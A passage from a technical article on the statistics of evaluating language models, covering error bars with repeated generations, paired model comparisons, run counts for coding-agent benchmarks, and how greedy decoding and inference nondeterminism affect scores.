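4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled values of μ.

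In the simulations with grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured it, because the simulated data came from the same priors that the analysis assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

A simpler Bayesian approach treats each prompt separately. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) gives each prompt's outcomes their own prior and reports the resulting average with an interval, a method tested on small mathematics competitions. The prior matters when k is small. A uniform prior on each pass probability turns five passes out of five into an estimate of 6/7. In the 500-prompt example, the same prior would lower the expected estimate from 60% to 57.1%, a shift more than four times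 the standard error for the fixed benchmark. A hierarchical model largely avoids this shift because it learns from the other prompts that pass probabilities near 0 and 1 are common.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends hierarchical models to evaluations with more levels, such as attempts within tasks within subject areas. The UK AI Security Institute distributes the method as free software. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares such models with the one-level bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimate of how much reasoning helped was a quarter as sensitive to changes in the available data as the bootstrap estimate.

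Hierarchical models, like the mixed models that NIST recommends, require extra assumptions. They are most useful when the benchmark is small, the number of attempts varies or the tasks have several levels.

### What software and leaderboards report

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, avoids the pooling mistake by default. According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, it averages the repeated generations ("epochs") for each prompt ("sample") before calculating metrics over the prompts. The standard error listed in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* is then √(s²(p̂)/n), which is correct for the population target. To calculate the fixed-benchmark interval, an evaluator needs the individual marks from before the averaging.

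The averaging also hides why a mark was 0. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that empty replies and detected refusals are scored 0 by default and lose their label when Inspect averages the epochs. An evaluator should count these replies before averaging.

The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench takes the other approach. The instructions on its official leaderboard for version 2.1 call for five attempts at each task. In September 2026, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page by the AI training data supplier Snorkel AI, listed GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ± 1.8. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the score is based on 445 attempts.

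The 95% margin of 1.8 points must come from the randomness of the answers alone, because it is too small to cover command-line tasks in general. A 95% interval for those would be ± 3.1 points even if all 445 attempts were independent, and it can only be wider because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. The 1.8-point margin corresponds to a within-prompt variance of about 0.04 and an ICC of about 0.66. With those values, the interval for command-line tasks in general would be about ± 5.9 points, more than three times as wide.

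Wang objects to Terminal-Bench's intervals because of this gap. Wang also suggests that people accept such small benchmarks for agents because they trust hard tasks, which nobody can solve by guessing. A single success on an important open problem would be convincing, but Wang argues that once models solve many of the tasks, the benchmark has to meet the usual statistical standards.

Terminal-Bench's tasks are hand-picked and do not come from a defined population, so the run-based margin correctly shows whether an agent's rank on these tasks could be due to a lucky run. But the tasks keep changing. Version 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks, and the announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0 reports 8 tasks removed and 19 fixed. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts. A margin that applies only to one version's tasks is of little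 use for the next version, and most readers want to know how an agent performs beyond those tasks.

Labeling each error bar with the kind of variation it covers would prevent most of the confusion. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* states that its margins for the 66 tasks of version 4.0 reflect variation between runs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* mentions only a 95% confidence interval, which a reader could easily take to cover new tasks.

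A developer's report can lead readers to make the pooling mistake even if it prints no error bar. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, and the model averaged 82%. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an online extract from the model's 2026 system card, reports this result and describes the test as 445 trials. A reader who put 445 into the binomial formula would get ± 3.6 points. With an ICC of 0.6, the interval for the population would be ± 6.6 points.

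### What to state with a score

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beside or below the score, along with the number of questions. With repeated generations, a reader needs somewhat more:

- the target, in words such as "these 500 prompts" or "prompts of this kind"
- the number of prompts, the number of generations per prompt and, if prompts come in related groups, the number of groups
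- whether the figure after "±" is one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval
- the method, such as the formula with s²(p̂)/n, a one-level bootstrap or a Wilson interval
- ŵ and σ̂², from which a reader can calculate the error for either target and for any other number of generations
- the model version, the sampling settings, the software around the model and the treatment of timeouts, refusals and missing answers
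- a link to the separate marks for each prompt and generation, if the evaluator can publish them.

For the running example, most of this fits in two sentences: "The model scored 60.0% on 500 prompts, with 5 generations each. The standard error is 1.8 points for prompts of this kind in general and 0.6 points for these 500 prompts alone (ŵ = 0.10, σ̂² = 0.14)."

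## Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the difference between their scores has a smaller error than a calculation from their separate error bars would give. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. The randomness in the models' answers doesn't cancel, so extra generations per prompt reduce the error of the difference far more than that of a single score.

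### The variance of a paired difference

In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts model B's mean mark from model A's on each prompt and averages the differences over the n prompts. This average equals the gap between the models' benchmark scores. If the prompts are independent, the variance of this gap is the variance of one prompt's difference divided by n.

Let p_A and p_B be the two models' pass probabilities on a prompt, and let ω² be the variance of p_A − p_B across prompts. Each model's mean of k marks also varies around its pass probability, with a variance of p(1−p)/k. If the two models' answers are independent given the prompt, these variances add. The law of total variance then gives

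**Var(A − B) = (ω² + w_A/k + w_B/k)/n.**

Shared difficulty cancels inside ω², which expands to

ω² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2·Cov(p_A, p_B).

The covariance is large when both models have high pass probabilities on the same prompts and low ones on the others. If their pass probabilities were equal on every prompt, ω² would be zero. There is no covariance to subtract from the within-prompt variances w_A and w_B, because a lucky answer from one model does not make a lucky answer from the other more likely.

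An unpaired comparison adds the squares of the two models' standard errors and leaves out the covariance. This is correct when the models answered different random sets of prompts, but it overstates the error when they answered the same prompts. Miller therefore calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance.

Suppose that model A is the model in the 500-prompt example. Model B also always solves 200 prompts, solves 200 half the time and never solves 100, but these are not all the same prompts. On 20 prompts that A always solves, B succeeds half the time, and on another 20 the reverse is true. The pass probabilities differ by 0.5 on 40 of the 500 prompts and agree on the rest, so ω² = 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. Each model has σ² = 0.14 and w = 0.10. The standard errors of the gap, in percentage points, are:

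| Generations per prompt, for each model | Unpaired, population target | Paired, population target | Fixed-benchmark target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 2.37 | 0.63 | 0 |

With one generation per prompt, pairing lowers the error in the difference between the models from 3.10 to 2.10 points. With ten generations per prompt, the error is 0.89 points with pairing and 2.45 without. Extra generations can reduce the variance of the paired difference by a factor of at most 1 + (w_A + w_B)/ω² = 11, compared with 1.71 for either model's own score.

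Both models need the extra generations. If the evaluator runs a new model ten times but reuses a single old run of the baseline, the paired error is 1.61 points, because the baseline's answers still contribute their full variance.

Comparing two models also changes the best way to split a budget between prompts and generations. If both models have the same w and cost per generation, the paired variance for a fixed total cost is lowest at k\* = √(w·c_p/(ω²·c_g)). If a prompt costs as much as 100 generations, the best k rises from 8 for a single score to about 22 for the comparison.

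Under the fixed-benchmark target, ω² drops out and pairing makes no difference, because the choice of prompts doesn't contribute to the error. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reports two sessions in which an unchanged baseline agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. The standard error estimated from the variation within tasks is 1.01 percentage points for one session and 1.44 for the difference between two. Applying the binomial formula to all the attempts would have given about 2.5 points for the difference.

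### What the disagreements reveal

With one generation per prompt, only the prompts that one model solves and the other fails affect the gap between their scores. If A alone solves b of the n prompts and B alone solves c, the gap is (b − c)/n. When the gap is small, its standard error is close to √(b + c)/n. The two models in the example disagree on about 110 of the 500 prompts, so the standard error is about √110/500, or 2.10 percentage points.

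McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the disagreements split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. With 110 disagreements, one model needs a lead of about 21 prompts, or 4.1 points, for significance at the 5% level.

Most of these disagreements are luck. On a given prompt, the chance that the two marks differ is

p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B) + (p_A − p_B)².

Averaged over prompts, the first two terms are w_A and w_B. Only the last term reflects a real difference between the models. In the example, 90 of the 110 disagreements come from prompts that both models solve half the time. Two runs of model A would disagree on about 100 prompts.

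Comparing a change with a rerun is therefore a useful check. Liu and Han (2026) did this for coding-agent harnesses, or scaffolds, in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. At the median, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. By the formula above, the typical harness swap barely changed the pass probabilities.

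There were exceptions. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but led one of them by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed 40 pairs of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer prompts than an unpaired one, close to the factor of 0.48/0.22 = 2.18 in the example. Even so, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. The same was true of 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions.

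### The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate the smallest true difference it is likely to detect. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the test's power. The minimum detectable difference δ is then 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of prompts gives Miller's sample-size formula:

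**n = 2.80² · (ω² + w_A/k_A + w_B/k_B)/δ².**

The two models can have different numbers of generations, k_A and k_B. The ω² in Miller's formula already includes the covariance between the models, although Kotawala describes the formula as unpaired.

Miller gives an example with 198 prompts, ω² = 1/9 and w = 1/6 for each model. Going from one generation per prompt to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller derives ω² = 1/9 by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of pass probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, but this is an arithmetic error, because that correlation gives ω² = 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. With the corrected value, going from one generation to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, a slightly larger improvement than in the published example.

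For the two models in the 500-prompt example, the minimum detectable difference is 5.9 points with one generation per prompt and 2.5 with ten. It can't fall below 1.8 points however many generations the evaluator runs. Detecting a 1-point difference on prompts of this kind would take at least 1,570 prompts.

As with a single score, adding prompts is better than adding generations per prompt if new prompts are freely available. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,300 prompts with one generation each, or about 785 with ten each. The second option uses 7,850 generations per model instead of 4,300.

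### How the two parts compare between real models

The value of repetition depends on how ω² compares with w_A + w_B. Wang measured both by applying the paired comparison to every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in total. Separating the two parts required data with many answers per question, such as MATH500. Where there was only one answer per question, as on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Wang could estimate only the total variance. The plots leave out pairs whose gap exceeds five standard errors, because the better model is already clear.

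Wang found that the within-prompt part of the error in a paired difference is usually larger than the between-prompt part. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling the answers. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth, so averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

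On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical figures for models that score around 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

With one answer per question from each model, the total variance of the difference on one question is close to p(1−p), where p is the accuracy of either model. In the 500-prompt example, p(1−p) is 0.24 and the true variance is 0.22. The standard error of a paired gap is therefore about the same as the binomial standard error of one score.

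Wang explains the rule with the beta distribution described earlier. If two models have identical pass probabilities that follow Beta(p, 1−p), then ω² is zero and each model's within-prompt variance is p(1−p)/2, so the two variances add up to p(1−p). Real models do not have identical pass probabilities, yet the rule often holds. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the between-prompt part was larger at a low temperature and the within-prompt part was larger at a higher one, but the total hardly changed. The explanation is therefore incomplete, and Wang calls for more data at low temperatures.

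The rule has several exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance have a larger variance, closer to that of two unrelated models. Two results on SWE-bench Verified from SWE-Fixer, a program-repair system, are also exceptions because it applies a deterministic filter instead of drawing a fresh answer. Some Llama results varied less from answer to answer than expected, which Wang attributes to faulty settings.

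Recent coding agents can also disagree on far fewer tasks than the rule predicts. In Liu and Han's experiment, five of the seven models passed roughly 30% to 60% of the hardest tasks. At those pass rates, the rule predicts disagreement on at least a fifth of the tasks, but Liu and Han observed 13%. An evaluator who has the marks for each prompt should count the disagreements and use the rule only when a publication gives just total scores.

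### When averaging makes a trivial difference significant

Extra generations can make a very small difference statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A has a 60% chance of being right on every question and model B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 1-point difference. But the difference is the same on every question, so ω² is zero and the standard error keeps shrinking as k grows. About 375 answers per question would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to Miller's formula.

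That difference may not matter in practice. If users take a majority vote over many answers, both models approach 100%. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and report the size of the difference along with its statistical significance.

A model with a higher average can also solve fewer questions when both models get many attempts. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers from many attempts, A eventually solves every question and B stays at 50%.

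### How many runs SWE-bench Verified needs

Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs a comparison of coding agents needs. They tested three models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, in two harnesses. They ran each of the six combinations at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. Ten runs of each configuration on 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an attempt at a task. The spread between single runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, so they warn that a published improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

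Their calculation starts from the standard deviation s between runs, which had a median of 1.5 points. The difference between two averages of k runs has a standard error of s·√(2/k). Setting the difference Δ that the evaluator wants to detect equal to 2.80 of these standard errors gives

k = 2 · (2.80 · s/Δ)².

Detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (2.80 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 35.3, or 36 after rounding up. With the smallest standard deviation in the study, 0.7 points, detecting a 1-point difference would take 8 runs per agent, and with the largest, 1.8 points, it would take 51.

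These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. Since s² is w/n, the formula is Miller's with ω² set to zero. It tests whether one agent has a higher expected score on SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't account for the chance that the other agent would score higher on another 500 software problems.

Even a small ω² makes differences between agents harder to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues did not estimate ω², but if it is 0.02, as in the running example, the standard error with s = 1.5 and 9 runs per agent rises from 0.71 to 0.95 points. The chance of detecting a 2-point difference then falls from 80% to about 56%, and getting it back to 80% would take about 41 runs per agent. With 36 runs per agent, the chance of detecting a 1-point difference would be only about 28%, and no number of runs on 500 tasks could raise it above about 35%.

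### How often one run reverses a ranking

If the measured gap is normally distributed, the chance that the weaker model comes out ahead depends only on the true gap divided by the standard error of the measured gap. Suppose one model in the 500-prompt example were 2 points better and the variances stayed the same. On the same prompts, a single run of each model would put the wrong one first about 16% of the time. With ten runs of each, this would happen about 0.1% of the time.

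Zhang and colleagues found a similar risk on the GPQA science questions. Averaged over many generations, Ministral 8B consistently beat Llama 3.1 8B, but with one generation per prompt, Llama scored higher about 20% of the time. A 20% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.84 standard errors. Five generations per prompt would widen the gap to 1.88 standard errors and cut the chance of a reversal to about 3%.

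The risk grows when a table ranks more models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares four models on 200 questions by repeatedly drawing one recorded run per question for each model. In 29.3% of the draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. The models' averages were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%, so two neighbouring pairs were less than 2 points apart.

A single pass is more likely to misrank models whose results vary from run to run. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose software failures, the agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes with the weaker model Luna. A rival agent using the same model scored between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have won a comparison based on one pass. Results were mixed across the three passes for 32% to 36% of cases with Luna, but for only 7% to 8% with the stronger model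 Sol.

Comparing models on a single task can require far more runs, because chance differences can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents one machine-learning program to improve and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. In comparisons using three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the observed differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

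A single run can still separate models that are far apart. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agent configurations once on each of 100 public tasks that involve predicting laboratory results. After correction for multiple comparisons, 17 of the 78 pairs differed significantly. Each of the 17 pairs included one of the six stronger configurations and one of the seven weaker ones, and the order within each group remained unresolved. Tiers represent such results better than a numbered ranking.

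### Giving both models the same random draws

Some of the within-prompt error can cancel out of the difference between two models' scores if the evaluator controls how both models sample their tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same random numbers for both models at each step, so if the models assign the same probabilities to the next token, they choose the same one. Each model's pass probabilities stay the same, but the sampling errors in the two scores tend to go in the same direction.

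If both models generate their answers with the same random numbers, their scores are no longer independent given the prompt, and the variance of the difference falls by twice their covariance. In experiments on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as with independent generation.

The method suits comparisons between closely related models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it. It requires access to the sampling software and, in its basic form, models that share a vocabulary, which rules out most comparisons between commercial models from different companies. The benefit probably also shrinks over long answers, because once the two texts differ, the same random number no longer tends to select the same token.

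## What greedy decoding and low temperature do to the error

With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so it should answer each prompt the same way every time. This would eliminate the within-prompt variance, but the between-prompt variance would grow to replace it. Greedy decoding may therefore be a poor substitute for repeated generations, even though it takes less compute.

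If a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, its pass probability on each prompt is 0 or 1, so the within-prompt variance w is 0 and the between-prompt variance σ² is μ(1−μ). The variance of the score is then μ(1−μ)/n for any number of generations. If greedy decoding leaves μ unchanged, a single greedy run has the same standard error under the population target as a single sampled run, and repeating the greedy run does not reduce it.

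In the 500-prompt example, suppose greedy decoding turns 100 of the half-solved prompts into certain passes and the other 100 into certain failures. The mean stays at 60%, and σ² rises from 0.14 to 0.24. The standard error is 2.19 points, and repeating the run does not reduce it. With sampling, five generations per prompt would lower it to 1.79 points.

Under the fixed-benchmark target, the greedy score measures greedy accuracy without error, but it can differ from the model's accuracy under sampling. If greedy decoding is equally likely to pass or fail each half-solved prompt, the greedy score will typically differ from the 60% accuracy under sampling by 1.41 points, as the score from a single sampled run does. Repeating the greedy run would not reduce this error because the score would be the same each time.

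Greedy decoding hurts comparisons between models the most, because they benefit the most from repeated generations. For the two models compared earlier, ten sampled generations per prompt cut the paired standard error from 2.10 to 0.89 points. If greedy decoding makes each model's answer to each half-solved prompt consistently right or consistently wrong, independently of the other answers, the error stays at 2.10 points.

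### Miller's two examples

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance and gives two examples with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. In the first, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the between-prompt variance σ² is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance w is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it always passes the questions whose pass probability was above one half and always fails the rest. The total variance of one generation is 1/4 at both temperatures, but σ², which repeated generations cannot remove, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

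In the second example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 1, the mean is 2/3 and σ² is 1/27. Three quarters of that range lies above one half, so the mean at temperature zero is 3/4 and σ² is 3/16, about five times as large. (Miller's paper prints the greedy pass rate as p = 1/4, but its own mean requires 3/4.)

The total variance of one generation falls slightly in this case, from 2/9 to 3/16, because the mean is closer to 1. But the greedy score is a biased estimate of accuracy at temperature 1. On 500 questions, its standard error would be 1.9 points and its bias 8.3 points.

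Longer answers do not follow this rounding rule. Suppose the first token has three options with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the first option leads to a wrong answer. Sampling solves the prompt 60% of the time, while greedy decoding never solves it.

### Lower temperatures on real benchmarks

A low but nonzero temperature also moves variance from within prompts to between them. In Wang's CRUXEval comparisons, described earlier, the within-prompt part was larger at temperature 0.8 and the between-prompt part was larger at 0.2, while the total was similar at both temperatures.

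The total also matched Wang's beta model at the low temperature, except for chain-of-thought answers, in which the LLM writes out its reasoning before answering.

Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature for single models on GSM8K and MuSR. As the temperature rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the pass probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B spread further into the middle of the range, while those of the 70B model changed less. A pilot at one temperature can therefore give the wrong split between within-prompt and between-prompt error for another temperature, particularly with a small model.

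### Greedy and sampled scores can differ by several points

Zhang and colleagues also compared greedy scores with averages over 50 sampled generations at temperature 0.7. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling on IFEval, but 24.8% and 29.0% on MuSR. The text of their paper assigns the 3.4-point gap to GSM8K, where their table actually shows 86.1% and 85.6%. The table below gives the greedy score minus the sampled score, in points:

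| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +3.4 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | +3.4 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| MuSR | −4.2 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

Llama 8B's gaps on IFEval and MuSR are unlikely to be due to chance. If greedy answers were no better or worse than random draws, the within-prompt shares calculated earlier imply that the greedy score would typically differ from the sampled average by about 1.3 points on either benchmark. The same results show that greedy decoding gives a less precise score than repeated sampling. Ministral's standard error on MuSR was 1.82 points with greedy decoding and 0.91 with 50 sampled generations.

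Older chat models usually did better with greedy decoding. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that it gave higher scores than sampling at temperature 1.0 on most benchmarks. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, was the main exception. The decoding method could also reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding and trailed it by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

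Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, often do worse with greedy decoding because they get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted an answer as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. On AIME mathematics contest problems at temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers, the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%, and QwQ-32B in 4%.

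Most of the models looped more on harder problems, so greedy decoding can lower scores most on the problems meant to be difficult. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% on a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6.

Some stronger models are less sensitive to temperature. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code for 3D models, changing the temperature between 0, 0.7 and 1.0 made no clear difference to the results of Gemini 3 Flash or Pro. But no general correction can convert a greedy score into a sampled one, because even the direction of the difference depends on the model and the task.

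Greedy decoding is the right choice when the evaluator wants to know greedy accuracy, for example because a product will use the model that way. It is also useful for comparing training methods. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that training that concentrates a model's probabilities can raise its sampled score in the same way a lower temperature would. This effect does not change greedy scores, because rescaling the probabilities does not change which token is most probable.

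### Why temperature zero is often not deterministic

In practice, greedy answers often vary, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. They vary because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. The post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

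The order of additions varies because servers handle many requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The server groups a request with whatever others arrive at about the same time, so the batch size varies.
2. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, divide long sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The different order of additions slightly changes the scores that the model assigns to tokens.
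4. These changes carry through later layers and steps, and can eventually change the token that the software selects.

Parallel hardware only partly explains why answers vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even when a kernel gives identical results for the same batch every time, a user can get different answers because the request lands in different batches. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying server load as the primary cause and noted that the problem also affects servers without GPUs. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other requests in the batch can affect which parts a token uses.

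Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. They ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On MATH500, more than 90% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model diverged at some point with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

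Under BF16, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across set-ups was 1.04 points on MATH500 and 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The AIME figure is about the same as the standard deviation of the percentage of heads in 30 independent coin tosses. It is a rough estimate from 12 scores, and a change of hardware may have affected several answers at once, but it is too large for the greedy score to be treated as exact. Under FP32, the standard deviation was 0.12 points on MATH500 and zero on AIME 2024.

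Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs if the evaluator has enough compute, and using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16.

### What batch-invariant inference changes

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested such kernels in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt at varying batch sizes produced three or four different outputs. In a harder test, which randomly batched prompts of different lengths cut from one long text, one prompt produced 18 different outputs. In deterministic mode, each prompt produced a single output in every test. This mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average, and its developers recommended it mainly for debugging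 and reproducibility.

*DiFR* notes that results are identical only when the model, software and device all stay the same, so a second laboratory with different GPUs may still get different answers.

The deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. Each request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so the same prompt and seed always give the same answer. This makes a sampled evaluation reproducible without changing the pass probabilities, which are averages over all possible seeds. Wang notes that lowering the temperature, unlike fixing the seed, changes the mean score over all seeds.

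Fixing the seed does not make the score more precise, because one run is still a single draw and repeating it reproduces that draw. To reduce the within-prompt part of the error, the evaluator needs to run each prompt with k different seeds, and can publish the seeds so that others can reproduce all k runs.

### Coding agents at temperature zero

The SWE-bench Verified runs by Bjarnason and colleagues show how temperature zero affects coding agents. The table gives each agent's mean score and the standard deviation between runs:

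| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, minimal harness | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, minimal harness | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, minimal harness | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
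| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The spread between runs did not shrink for any of the six agents. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs, so the apparent increases could be due to chance. But if w were zero, there would have been no spread between runs.

DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Looping may also have contributed, though they did not measure it. Devstral-2's scores barely changed, probably in part because its recommended temperature was already close to zero.

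At temperature zero, two attempts still diverged, but later. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at a task from the Django web framework shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different parts of the code, and only the second solved the task.

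Small differences have less opportunity to grow in shorter tasks. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that scores on mathematics problems were steadier at temperature zero than at other temperatures, although repeated runs still differed.

### Scoring the probability of the correct token

For questions that the model answers in a single token, an evaluator can remove the within-prompt variance without changing the quantity being estimated. Miller's method uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct token as the mark. If the model gives the correct letter of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7, the mark is 0.7. This is the pass probability itself, so it doesn't depend on which answer is sampled.

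The variance of the score is then σ²/n, which sampling would reach only with infinitely many generations per question. In Miller's uniform case, this is a third of the variance from one sampled answer per question. Greedy decoding also removes w, but by rounding each pass probability to 0 or 1, which raises σ² to 1/4 in that case.

If the prompts in the 500-prompt example had single-token answers, one pass would give marks of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a score of exactly 60%. The standard error would be 1.67 points for the population target and zero for the fixed benchmark. Because the marks are fractions, the evaluator should compute the population standard error from their sample variance, as √(s²/n), and not from the binomial formula.

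The probabilities must match the settings under test. If the target is accuracy at temperature 0.7 with a top-p cut-off, the evaluator has to apply both before reading the probability. Rescaling the probabilities so that the answer letters add up to 1 also changes the target if the model sometimes begins its response with another token. For example, if the letters' probabilities added up to 0.9 before rescaling, a correct letter's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

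The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that rounding can make these differ slightly between runs.

This shortcut doesn't work for chain-of-thought answers, because the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning before it. Let q be the probability of the correct final token after a given chain of reasoning. The pass probability p is the average of q over every chain the model might write, weighted by how likely each chain is. There are too many chains to sum over, so the evaluator has to sample them.

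Using q as the mark for each sampled chain would still give the right average, but it would remove little of the variance. By the law of total variance,

p(1−p) = E[q(1−q)] + Var(q),

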